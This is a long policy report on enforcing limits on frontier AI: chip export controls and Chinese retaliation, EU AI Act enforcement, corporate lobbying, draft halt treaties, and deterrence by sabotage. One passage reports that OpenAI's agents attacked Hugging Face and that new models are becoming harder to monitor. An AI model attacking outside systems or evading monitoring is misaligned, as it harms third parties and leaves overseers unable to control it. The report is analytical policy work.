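All three protests that led to no action came during a truce. When Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips in May 2025, China denounced the warning but kept lifting the measures it had imposed over tariffs, the Star Tribune reported in *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend advanced computer*. After the 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries, the ministry only urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices". During a truce, retaliation also puts tariff relief at risk.

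But China responded most strongly to the affiliates rule, which appeared while an earlier truce was in force. The rule threatened subsidiaries in every industry, including many that had nothing to do with advanced chips. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects a similar reaction if Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. China seems more likely to respond when a measure covers many companies or threatens its plans to make its own chips.

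Analysts told The Straits Times that China held back in November because Beijing wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule and Xi would like calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. They said he may also hope that Trump will restrain officials who want tougher controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next US restriction went further. Mertens counted any countersanction within a year, so by his standard it is far too early to classify the November rule as unanswered.

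### Weaker members of the coalition

Beijing has seldom singled out the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, which suggests that splitting the coalition is not its main aim. Its licence requirements for gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths apply to buyers everywhere, and its December 2024 ban targeted the United States, the coalition's strongest member. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, nevertheless saw the ban partly as a warning to the other three countries about joining US controls. The ban also prohibited third countries from passing the minerals on to American buyers.

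Universal licences also let officials discriminate covertly, by approving one country's applications quickly and delaying another's. Outsiders would see only a delay. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, but only 9.6 per cent went to the United States, the lowest share on record, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). Slow licensing could explain the low share and would fit the complaints from US officials, but American buyers may also have been turning to other suppliers.

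The Nexperia case is the best evidence that pressure on a weaker member of a coalition can work. China retaliated against a Dutch company within days, foreign carmakers complained, and the Dutch minister backed down. But the Netherlands kept its export controls on ASML's machines, which matter much more to China's chip industry. Japan also kept its controls on chipmaking equipment after China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military in January 2026, in a dispute over Taiwan.

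Restricting mineral exports to every country can also encourage the coalition's members to cooperate. On 17 November, Trump used a summit with India, Australia and Japan to promote deals that would make them less dependent on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. A country that China had exempted from its restrictions would have had less reason to pay for such deals.

### What retaliation has won

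Retaliation has worked best against new measures. In the spring of 2025, while rare-earth shipments were slow, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up its export approvals. Later that month, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip, which it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets. Washington also suspended the affiliates rule only six weeks after it took effect.

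China's retaliation did not force Washington to abandon the main controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024. China paused its ban on selling minerals to the United States in November 2025, but the chip restrictions that had provoked the ban stayed in place. Washington began licensing the H200 chip two months later, but Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy it, which suggests that Beijing had not fought hard for that concession.

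Trade agreements make it hard to tell what produced each result. China imposed the April 2025 rare-earth licences in response to tariffs, but they also gave it leverage over chips. The Busan truce covered tariffs, rare earths, port fees and export controls together. Trump also had other reasons to settle, since US tariffs had risen high enough to hurt American importers and Nvidia was lobbying hard to keep its Chinese customers.

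Measures that Washington never adopted are even harder to count. CNA cites US media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, and he told reporters that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". Fear of losing mineral supplies may have contributed to the delay, but it did not prevent the November rule, even though Washington knew the minerals pause was about to expire.

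Each American retreat may make the next round of retaliation more likely. In the earlier decision model with tighter enforcement, the target does better by retaliating than by complying once it sees more than a 44 per cent chance of getting the restriction lifted. Beijing's recent experience gives it reason to believe it can reverse a new restriction, though not the whole system of chip controls.

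Retaliation can also hurt the country that uses it. Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, earns more than 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). Its shares fell about 8 per cent after China's new export controls on robots, although analysts at Citi expected no immediate effect on the supply chain.

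### Stockpiles and new suppliers

A buyer with large stocks can wait out an export ban, so the supplier has reason to keep those stocks small. China's gallium export licences require a committed use for each shipment, and USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reported that this made it hard to rebuild stocks outside China. The price in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. At the end of 2025, American users held about 3,400 kilograms, enough for only nine weeks.

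The US-specific ban was much less effective. It was in force for most of 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal rose from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms that year. The 2025 total was 6,000 kilograms more than American companies reported using. Those companies' stocks hardly changed, so the surplus probably went to dealers, companies outside the survey or a government reserve.

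Most of the gallium probably originated in China. In earlier years Canada, Japan and Germany supplied two-thirds of US imports, but those countries produce almost none of the world's primary gallium. Some of the metal may have come from recycled scrap, and some arrived after China paused the ban in November. Total US imports equalled less than 3 per cent of Chinese output, so a small diversion through third countries would have been enough to supply them. The average import price rose by about a third, which at 2025 consumption would have cost American users only around $2.7 million a year.

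Other countries could replace Chinese gallium fairly quickly if someone paid for it. Idle plants outside China, Japan and Russia could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times American consumption. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

The main obstacle for new producers outside China is price. Chinese producers have enough spare capacity to raise output by more than three-quarters, so they could flood the market and push prices down as soon as a competitor opened. Governments can protect new producers by guaranteeing them a minimum price, as the Pentagon did for the American rare-earth company MP Materials in July 2025.

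Magnets will take longer. MP Materials plans to bring its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year from 2028, about a fifth of what the United States needed in 2025. The Pentagon also has to move its suppliers off Chinese magnets, because US law will bar them from using these magnets in weapons from January 2027.

China's dominance in gallium and rare-earth magnets looks easier to break than ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which no competitor has matched despite years of heavy Chinese spending. Beijing's threat to restrict rare earths is therefore probably more useful now than it will be in 2030. That gives Beijing a reason to demand concessions soon, but each threat also gives buyers another reason to pay for alternatives.

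## When the target is a company

A company targeted by restrictions can move, sue, withhold its products, and pay lobbyists in the enforcing countries. It cannot ban gallium exports or impose tariffs as a state can, but it can ask its own government to retaliate. Companies build most frontier AI models and nearly all the chips, so a coalition enforcing restrictions would face these responses early.

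The evidence on how companies respond comes from European Union law, US chip controls and arguments over American bills. None of these measures orders a developer to stop, so they put less pressure on companies than a halt would.

| Response | What a company can do | Can a state do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Shift its headquarters, staff or computing to another country | No, though it can place some projects abroad |
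| Withhold products | Leave a market or launch there late | Yes, through export bans |
| Litigate | Challenge the rule in the enforcer's own courts | Rarely; it normally goes to a body such as the World Trade Organization |
| Lobby | Fund campaigns and speak as a domestic employer | Partly; US law bars foreign governments from funding election campaigns |
| Comply on paper | Publish policies that nobody checks | Yes, by signing a treaty and enforcing it loosely |
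| Seek retaliation | Ask its home government for tariffs or sanctions | It can retaliate by itself |

### Moving away and holding back

A company gains little by moving if a rule applies based on where its customers are. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it, replied that the bill covered every company doing business in California, so leaving would not help.

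The US chip controls depend on whether a company is Chinese, which gives a Chinese developer more reason to move, though its home government may object. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then said it would review the deal. Relocation would be a harder problem for a halt, because a developer could move to a country outside the coalition and sell nothing to the members while it worked.

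Companies threaten to leave a market more readily than they leave it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Partial withdrawal is more common than full withdrawal. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and European companies were not allowed to use them under the licence. But Meta published the weights elsewhere, so anyone willing to ignore the licence could still get a copy.

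Rough arithmetic helps explain why companies stay. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is normally 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, at a profit margin of 20 per cent, earns a profit there equal to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so it would be better off staying even if it were fined the maximum every year. If it made only a tenth of its sales in the EU, its profit there would be 2 per cent of turnover, and it would do better to leave if it could neither comply nor avoid the fines. Many AI developers make no profit yet, so expected future sales matter more to them than this year's margin.

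A company's threat to withdraw is also weak against a government that cares mainly about safety, since such a government wants a dangerous model gone. The threat works better against a government that fears its businesses will fall behind.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Act applies in 27 states, but a single body, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces it against developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT). A developer therefore cannot win an exemption by pressuring the most reluctant member state, as a target might with a looser coalition.

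The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can, in extreme cases, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Developers have extra safety duties if they use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, which is ten times the threshold at which the draft treaty would ban a training run.

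Even a recall is a form of punishment. The developer loses European sales, but it keeps the model and can train a larger one.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

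In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, after a series of safety incidents that included an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under its new powers.

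Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act, and can expect closer questioning about how they comply.

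Signing proves little by itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a developer used. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself. These would help it check claims about a finished model but would not uncover a training run that a company had never mentioned.

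Litigation is slower than AI development. The Commission fined Google in 2018, and the EU's highest court only recently upheld the fine, at €4.1 billion. An appeal does not normally suspend an EU decision, so a company that eventually wins can still lose eight years of business. But an enforcer that expects to defend every order in court will choose its orders carefully.

The EU has also postponed part of the law. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Neither delay affects the powers over general-purpose models. The package also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

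American pressure was only one possible cause of the delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

### The home government takes over

Most of the companies facing EU digital law are American, and the US government has defended them. It has mainly objected to the Digital Markets Act, which governs how the largest platforms treat competitors, to the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and to taxes on digital services.

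| Date | US action | Rules in dispute | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs over foreign digital rules | Platforms | Policy instruction |
| April 2025 | Letter opposing the draft AI code of practice | AI | Diplomatic pressure |
| December 2025 | Warning of fees or restrictions on European service companies | Platforms and taxes | Threat |
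| December 2025 | Visa bans on former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners | Platforms | Measure |
| June 2026 | 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax | Taxes | Threat |
| July 2026 | Trade investigation after the EU fined Google | Platforms | Announcement |
| October 2026 | Refusal to cut tariffs on EU steel unless Brussels softens enforcement | Platforms | Existing tariffs used as leverage |
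| November 2026 | Warning against an EU-wide digital tax | Taxes | Diplomatic pressure |

Only the letter of April 2025 was about AI rules, and the Commission published the code anyway three months later. Washington has not announced a tariff or a trade investigation aimed at the AI Act's rules for models. It has had no reason to, since the Commission has not yet fined an American developer under them. In August, Scott (2026) argued in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance even as their wider digital relationship worsened.

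The Google case is the best indication of what an AI fine might provoke. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million, just over $1 billion, under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Donald Trump promised an immediate investigation into the "robbing" of American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He planned to use Section 301, a provision of US trade law that allows tariffs in response to practices the US judges unfair. Bade reports in *Trump droht der EU mit weiteren Zöllen* that Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was willing to negotiate if the EU lifted the fines.

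Four months later the investigation had apparently not begun. In late November Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion column, was still urging Trump to open it. The tariffs of up to 15 per cent that Washington proposed for EU goods on 25 November came from a separate inquiry into excess manufacturing capacity (US trade representative's office, USTR, 2026). But National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) notes that the rate could rise to 20 per cent if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, and US officials could use the threat of an increase in an argument over digital rules.

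Google, meanwhile, seems to have given some ground. It had until 21 September to comply or face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, according to New University's *EU fines Google $1 billion over Digital Markets Acts violations* (2026). Based on the 2024 revenue of its parent, Alphabet, of $350 billion, the maximum penalty would be about $48 million a day and would match the original fine in three weeks. About a week before the deadline, Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its own services. Washington's threats had not removed the daily penalty, and Google did not rely on them to remove it.

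Fear of retaliation may still have made the Commission gentler. 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper relaying a Politico report, notes that Google's latest fine is much smaller than those of the past decade and describes a shift towards technical orders that involve no fine. One such order made Google share search data with competitors. Some European digital companies think the Commission has lost its nerve. Alexandre de Streel, an academic at a Brussels think tank, replies that the law is meant to change behaviour and that the size of a fine is a poor measure of whether it does.

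When a government helps its own companies in a dispute abroad, it can harm companies that have no part in the dispute. TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* reports that US officials named Mistral, an AI developer, alongside Spotify and DHL when they threatened European service companies in December 2025. Mistral could have faced fees or restrictions because of a dispute about other companies' platforms.

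American threats have also lost some force. The Greek newspaper To Pontiki (2026), citing Politico, reports that an unnamed EU diplomat said in November that Europe would suffer even if it held back from a digital tax. But TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that a tax would need the agreement of all 27 governments, and that several are reluctant. Washington therefore needs only one government to block a tax, whereas no single government can stop an AI Office investigation.

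### Nvidia and its own government

Nvidia's position is odder because the government restricting it is its own. The company has to screen its customers, and it loses a sale each time it turns one away. China and Hong Kong brought in $17.1 billion in the financial year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of revenue, according to its annual report.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has publicly opposed the controls. In Taipei in May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent. On an earnings call that month he said China would have AI in any case, and the question was whether it would run on American platforms. Nvidia did lose market share, but that is weak evidence of failure, because the controls were meant to keep its best chips out of China. Huang's point about American platforms is more serious but,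 like the rest of the backfire argument, it depends on how quickly Huawei can expand production.

The company has also fought specific rules. In January 2025 it publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped four months later. That autumn it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington in early December. Congress left the bill out of its annual defence legislation, and within days Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds.

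Nvidia's lobbying appears to have been very successful that week, but Trump's need to protect his trade talks with Beijing and foreign governments' dislike of the Diffusion Rule may also explain the results. Nvidia has also lost important arguments, as when Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and restricted rented computing in November 2026. The 25 per cent share may matter more in the long run than any meeting, because it gives the enforcing government income from each sale it permits.

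Other American companies lobbied for the restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, under which they would have been among the first to be supplied, as big buyers of chips. Anthropic had backed the Diffusion Rule and asked for stricter limits in some countries. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

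Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy, which raised questions about chip exports to China. Four days later, Trump said he "would not mind" seeing him back. Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. The board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November.

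Khaleej Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it had received input from senior US government officials, whom it did not name, and was confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. According to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026), Trump wrote that the country needed Huang's leadership and that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

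Trump's public support and the officials' advice are on record, but there is no public record of whether anyone told the board what to do. The board would have had little need for instructions, because its largest legal risk lies with the same government. The episode makes it harder to believe that Washington would severely punish Nvidia for a breach. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) reports that the company has set up a board committee on export controls, and that its finance chief said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

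### Developers that ask for limits

Some companies have asked governments to restrain them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to host outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier.

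An invented example shows why a company might sincerely support a rule that slows it down. Two developers share a market worth 100. If both race, each gets 50 and spends 20 on racing, which leaves 30. If both slow down, each gets 50 and loses 5 to the delay, which leaves 45. If only one races, it takes 80, or 60 after its costs, and its rival ends up with 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Both would therefore prefer a rule that slowed them equally, but each would oppose a rule that bound only itself. The common rule also needs enforcement, because a developer that breaks it alone gains 15. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be above 30 to deter them.

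A large company may also welcome regulation because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. A rule that costs €20 million a year to follow takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of €20 billion, and 20 per cent from a start-up with sales of €100 million. Export controls can help an American developer even more, since they restrict its Chinese competitors but not its own training runs.

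Specific proposals are a better guide than essays.

| Proposal | What it involved | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, a shutdown capability, audits and legal liability | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Vetoed |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | No state regulation of AI for ten years | Opposed | Had asked Washington to override state laws | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
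| EU code of practice, 2025 | Risk assessment, security and incident reports | Signed | Signed | In use |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Endorsed before passage | Asked that following the EU code should count as compliance | Signed into law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports | Supported, while asking for a federal law | Supported, while asking for a federal law | Signed into law |

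Both companies accepted disclosure rules, but OpenAI resisted the bill with the heaviest liability. Its preference for one national or international standard fits the example, since a single state's rule might bind some developers and miss others. But it also fits a wish for weaker rules, because a federal law that overrides the states could require very little. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic's record matches its stated views more closely, but the disclosure rules mostly required what it already did.

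None of the five proposals would have capped or slowed a training run, so we cannot infer from them whether either company would support a rule that made it give up a product. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Working with evaluators means giving up some secrecy, but it slows a developer very little. Both companies were still waiting for others to act on the pace of development itself. Their one respectable excuse is that competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law, so they would need governments to set the limit or at least permit it.

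## Sabotage, force and the risk of escalation

A determined state can continue a forbidden project even after enforcers have cut off its chips and sanctioned its economy. The enforcers then have to accept the project or disable it. No government is publicly known to have attacked a frontier AI project to stop it, so the evidence comes from two draft treaties, arguments about deterrence, and attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

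Governments escalate deliberately when they choose a step they know the other side will see as harsher, such as moving from sanctions to air strikes. They can also escalate by accident. A cyberattack meant to slow one training run might cut the power to a hospital, and the target would respond to the damage, whatever the attacker had intended. A dispute can also spread to another field without becoming more violent, as when China answered export controls on chips with export controls on minerals. Clear warnings help prevent accidental escalation, but they won't stop a government that has decided to escalate.

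### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out a sequence of steps that starts with a question and can end with bombing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, follows nearly the same sequence. Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the book.

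| Step | What happens | Safeguards and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One member tells another that it suspects a violation | The other must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Help from the Executive Council | The council shares what it knows and can hold closed technical sessions | No deadline |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspected site | Access within 24 hours; both sides approve the inspectors; at most 20 a year in one country |
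| Finding of a violation | The council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend disruption | No deadline |
| Outside pressure | Members use trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council | Must come before disruption, except in an emergency |
| "Protective Actions" | A member sabotages the project by cyber means, seizes chips or attacks AI facilities | Credible evidence; necessary and proportionate; a public statement of purpose, targets and conditions for stopping; council review |

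A member that attacks may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat is over. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression or to retaliate for it.

The two texts differ over who can order an inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China are the council's first members and inspections need consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. If Anyone Builds It proposes a council of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones, deciding by majority. With all 15 voting, eight members could send inspectors into the United States or China over its objections. Majority voting would make cheating harder,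 but it would also make both powers more reluctant to sign.

Under both texts, a member with credible evidence may attack alone without the council's prior approval, and the council reviews the decision afterwards. If China blocked an inspection under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States would have weaker evidence but could still claim a right to use force. The council reviewing its attack would initially have two members, the United States and China.

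*If Anyone Builds It* also lowers the burden of proof by presuming that any unauthorised training above the legal limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. If a company broke the limit while training a medical model, that would satisfy part of the test for attacking its data centre, though the attack would still have to be proportionate.

The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and a member running a secret project has already broken more important promises. Both texts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the bombing.

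Enforcement could also come too late. The deadlines for an explanation and for access add up to six days, not counting the council's deliberations. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation could pass the draft's limit for a new model in about seven hours. In six days it could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce anything dangerous.

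Scher and colleagues plan to have inspectors in such data centres beforehand, so warning should come early. But they acknowledge the concern that a state could expel the inspectors and move quickly, because their draft lets existing chips keep running. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if members instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips running, despite the greater risk, to preserve ordinary uses of AI.

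### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers can restrain each other without a long treaty negotiation. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think that a superintelligence project threatens rivals whether its makers keep control of it or lose it. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds, and they argue that a state that expects this has little reason to start one.

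*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack and survive. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The argument holds only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, make believable threats against it, and disable it without starting a war.

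Hendrycks and colleagues expect ordinary espionage to reveal a dangerous project, because they consider most AI companies easy to spy on. But a state that fears sabotage will conceal its most advanced work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a rival might then fire missiles at a data centre it wrongly believed to house the secret work. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also stresses how little rivals could see. There is no agreed signal, as unmistakable as a missile launch, that shows when an AI project has become intolerable.

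Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and protect secrets by reporting only whether a project broke the rules. Inspections would help a great deal, but they would require much of the negotiation that deterrence was supposed to avoid.

There is more agreement that a state could damage a project once it had found it. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against the fastest missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that security will improve, perhaps because AI systems will find and fix weaknesses. They also note that even in wars between capable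 states, cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target.

They also doubt that destroying data centres would stop progress for good, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, because they see the standoff as a way to gain time and push states towards verification, and do not intend it to last for decades.

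The hardest part of MAIM may be making the threat believable. In the nuclear standoff, each side threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack first because of what its rival might build. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, questioned whether such a system would be stable. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft agreement, argued the same year that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

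A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a rival's project has a chance p of succeeding if left alone and q after an attack. Success would cost the attacker D. The attack has a chance w of causing a war, which would cost W. Attacking makes sense only if

(p − q)D > wW

If war would be exactly as bad as the rival's success, the attacker should accept a risk of war no higher than p − q. The percentages are invented.

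| | Early in the project | Near the end | Near the end, with good backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if left alone (p) | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of success after an attack (q) | 6% | 36% | 55% |
| Highest risk of war worth accepting | 4% | 24% | 5% |

A threat to attack an AI project in its early stages is hard to believe, because the project will probably fail without an attack. The threat becomes believable when the project is close to succeeding, which is also when the attacker has the least time to check its evidence. If the project has good backups, even a late attack would gain too little to be worth the risk. Quiet sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, so targets would take a threat of sabotage more seriously.

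Rendall and colleagues, who cite RAND research on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

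Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that leaders consider preventive attacks, but it does little to support the claim that superpowers will refuse to accept a dangerous rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states keep conflict limited by agreeing in advance on what each step means, from espionage through covert and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. They also propose that states build large data centres far from cities. They prefer covert sabotage, which can pass for an ordinary technical fault, and expect physical strikes to be unnecessary. However, covert sabotage can deter a government only if it knows its rivals are capable of it. Otherwise, the government may respond to repeated unexplained failures by increasing the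 project's budget.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that good cyber defences would leave missiles as the only usable threat. They also warn that states competing under MAIM would want AI systems that are good at overpowering rivals, and that such systems might be more dangerous to everyone if they escaped control. They do not reject deterrence, however, because racing also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater.

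### Reasons to rush or hide

A target that expects enforcers to stop it later has a reason to finish sooner. Suppose a project would take three years at a careful pace, or 18 months if the developers skipped most of the safety testing. If the target thinks the coalition will be ready to disable the project in two years, only the 18-month version can finish in time.

The target may also decide to hide its project. In another invented example, success is worth 100. An open project costs 10 and has a 60 per cent chance of success. A hidden one costs 30, because the target has to disguise buildings and power supplies, and has a 50 per cent chance.

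| | Nobody interferes | Enforcers stop 80% of open projects and 20% of hidden ones |
|---|---|---|
| Open project | 50 | 2 |
| Hidden project | 20 | 10 |

If enforcers threaten to destroy projects, the target does better to hide its work until they can find more than 36 per cent of hidden projects. Without the threat, it would work in the open, where outsiders could see the work and perhaps persuade the target to be careful. Enforcers who get better at destroying projects before they get better at finding them may therefore end up knowing less about what the target is doing.

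This result is uncomfortable for people who want a halt because they fear losing control of AI. Some projects would never start, as they want, but the remaining projects would be hurried or secret, with less testing and no outside critics.

The start of a treaty would be an obvious time to hide equipment. If Anyone Builds It would give members 120 days to declare their large chip clusters and move them to monitored sites. A government planning to cheat would divert chips before or during that period, when inspectors would have no complete inventory to check their findings against. Both drafts offer protection and asylum to whistleblowers, who may be the best hope of discovering undeclared chips.

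### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Saddam Hussein responded by releasing the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. By a widely cited estimate, the nuclear programme grew from about 400 people to 7,000. It used several sites and methods, and international inspectors missed most of it until after the 1991 Gulf War.

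Historians disagree about whether Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb or provoked the first serious attempt to build one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a weapon, and that the attack led it to make a firm decision to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and inspectors would have been watching. Defenders of the attack reply that the secret programme Iraq pursued afterwards was slow, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The attack may have both removed one route to a bomb and made Iraq try much harder on another.

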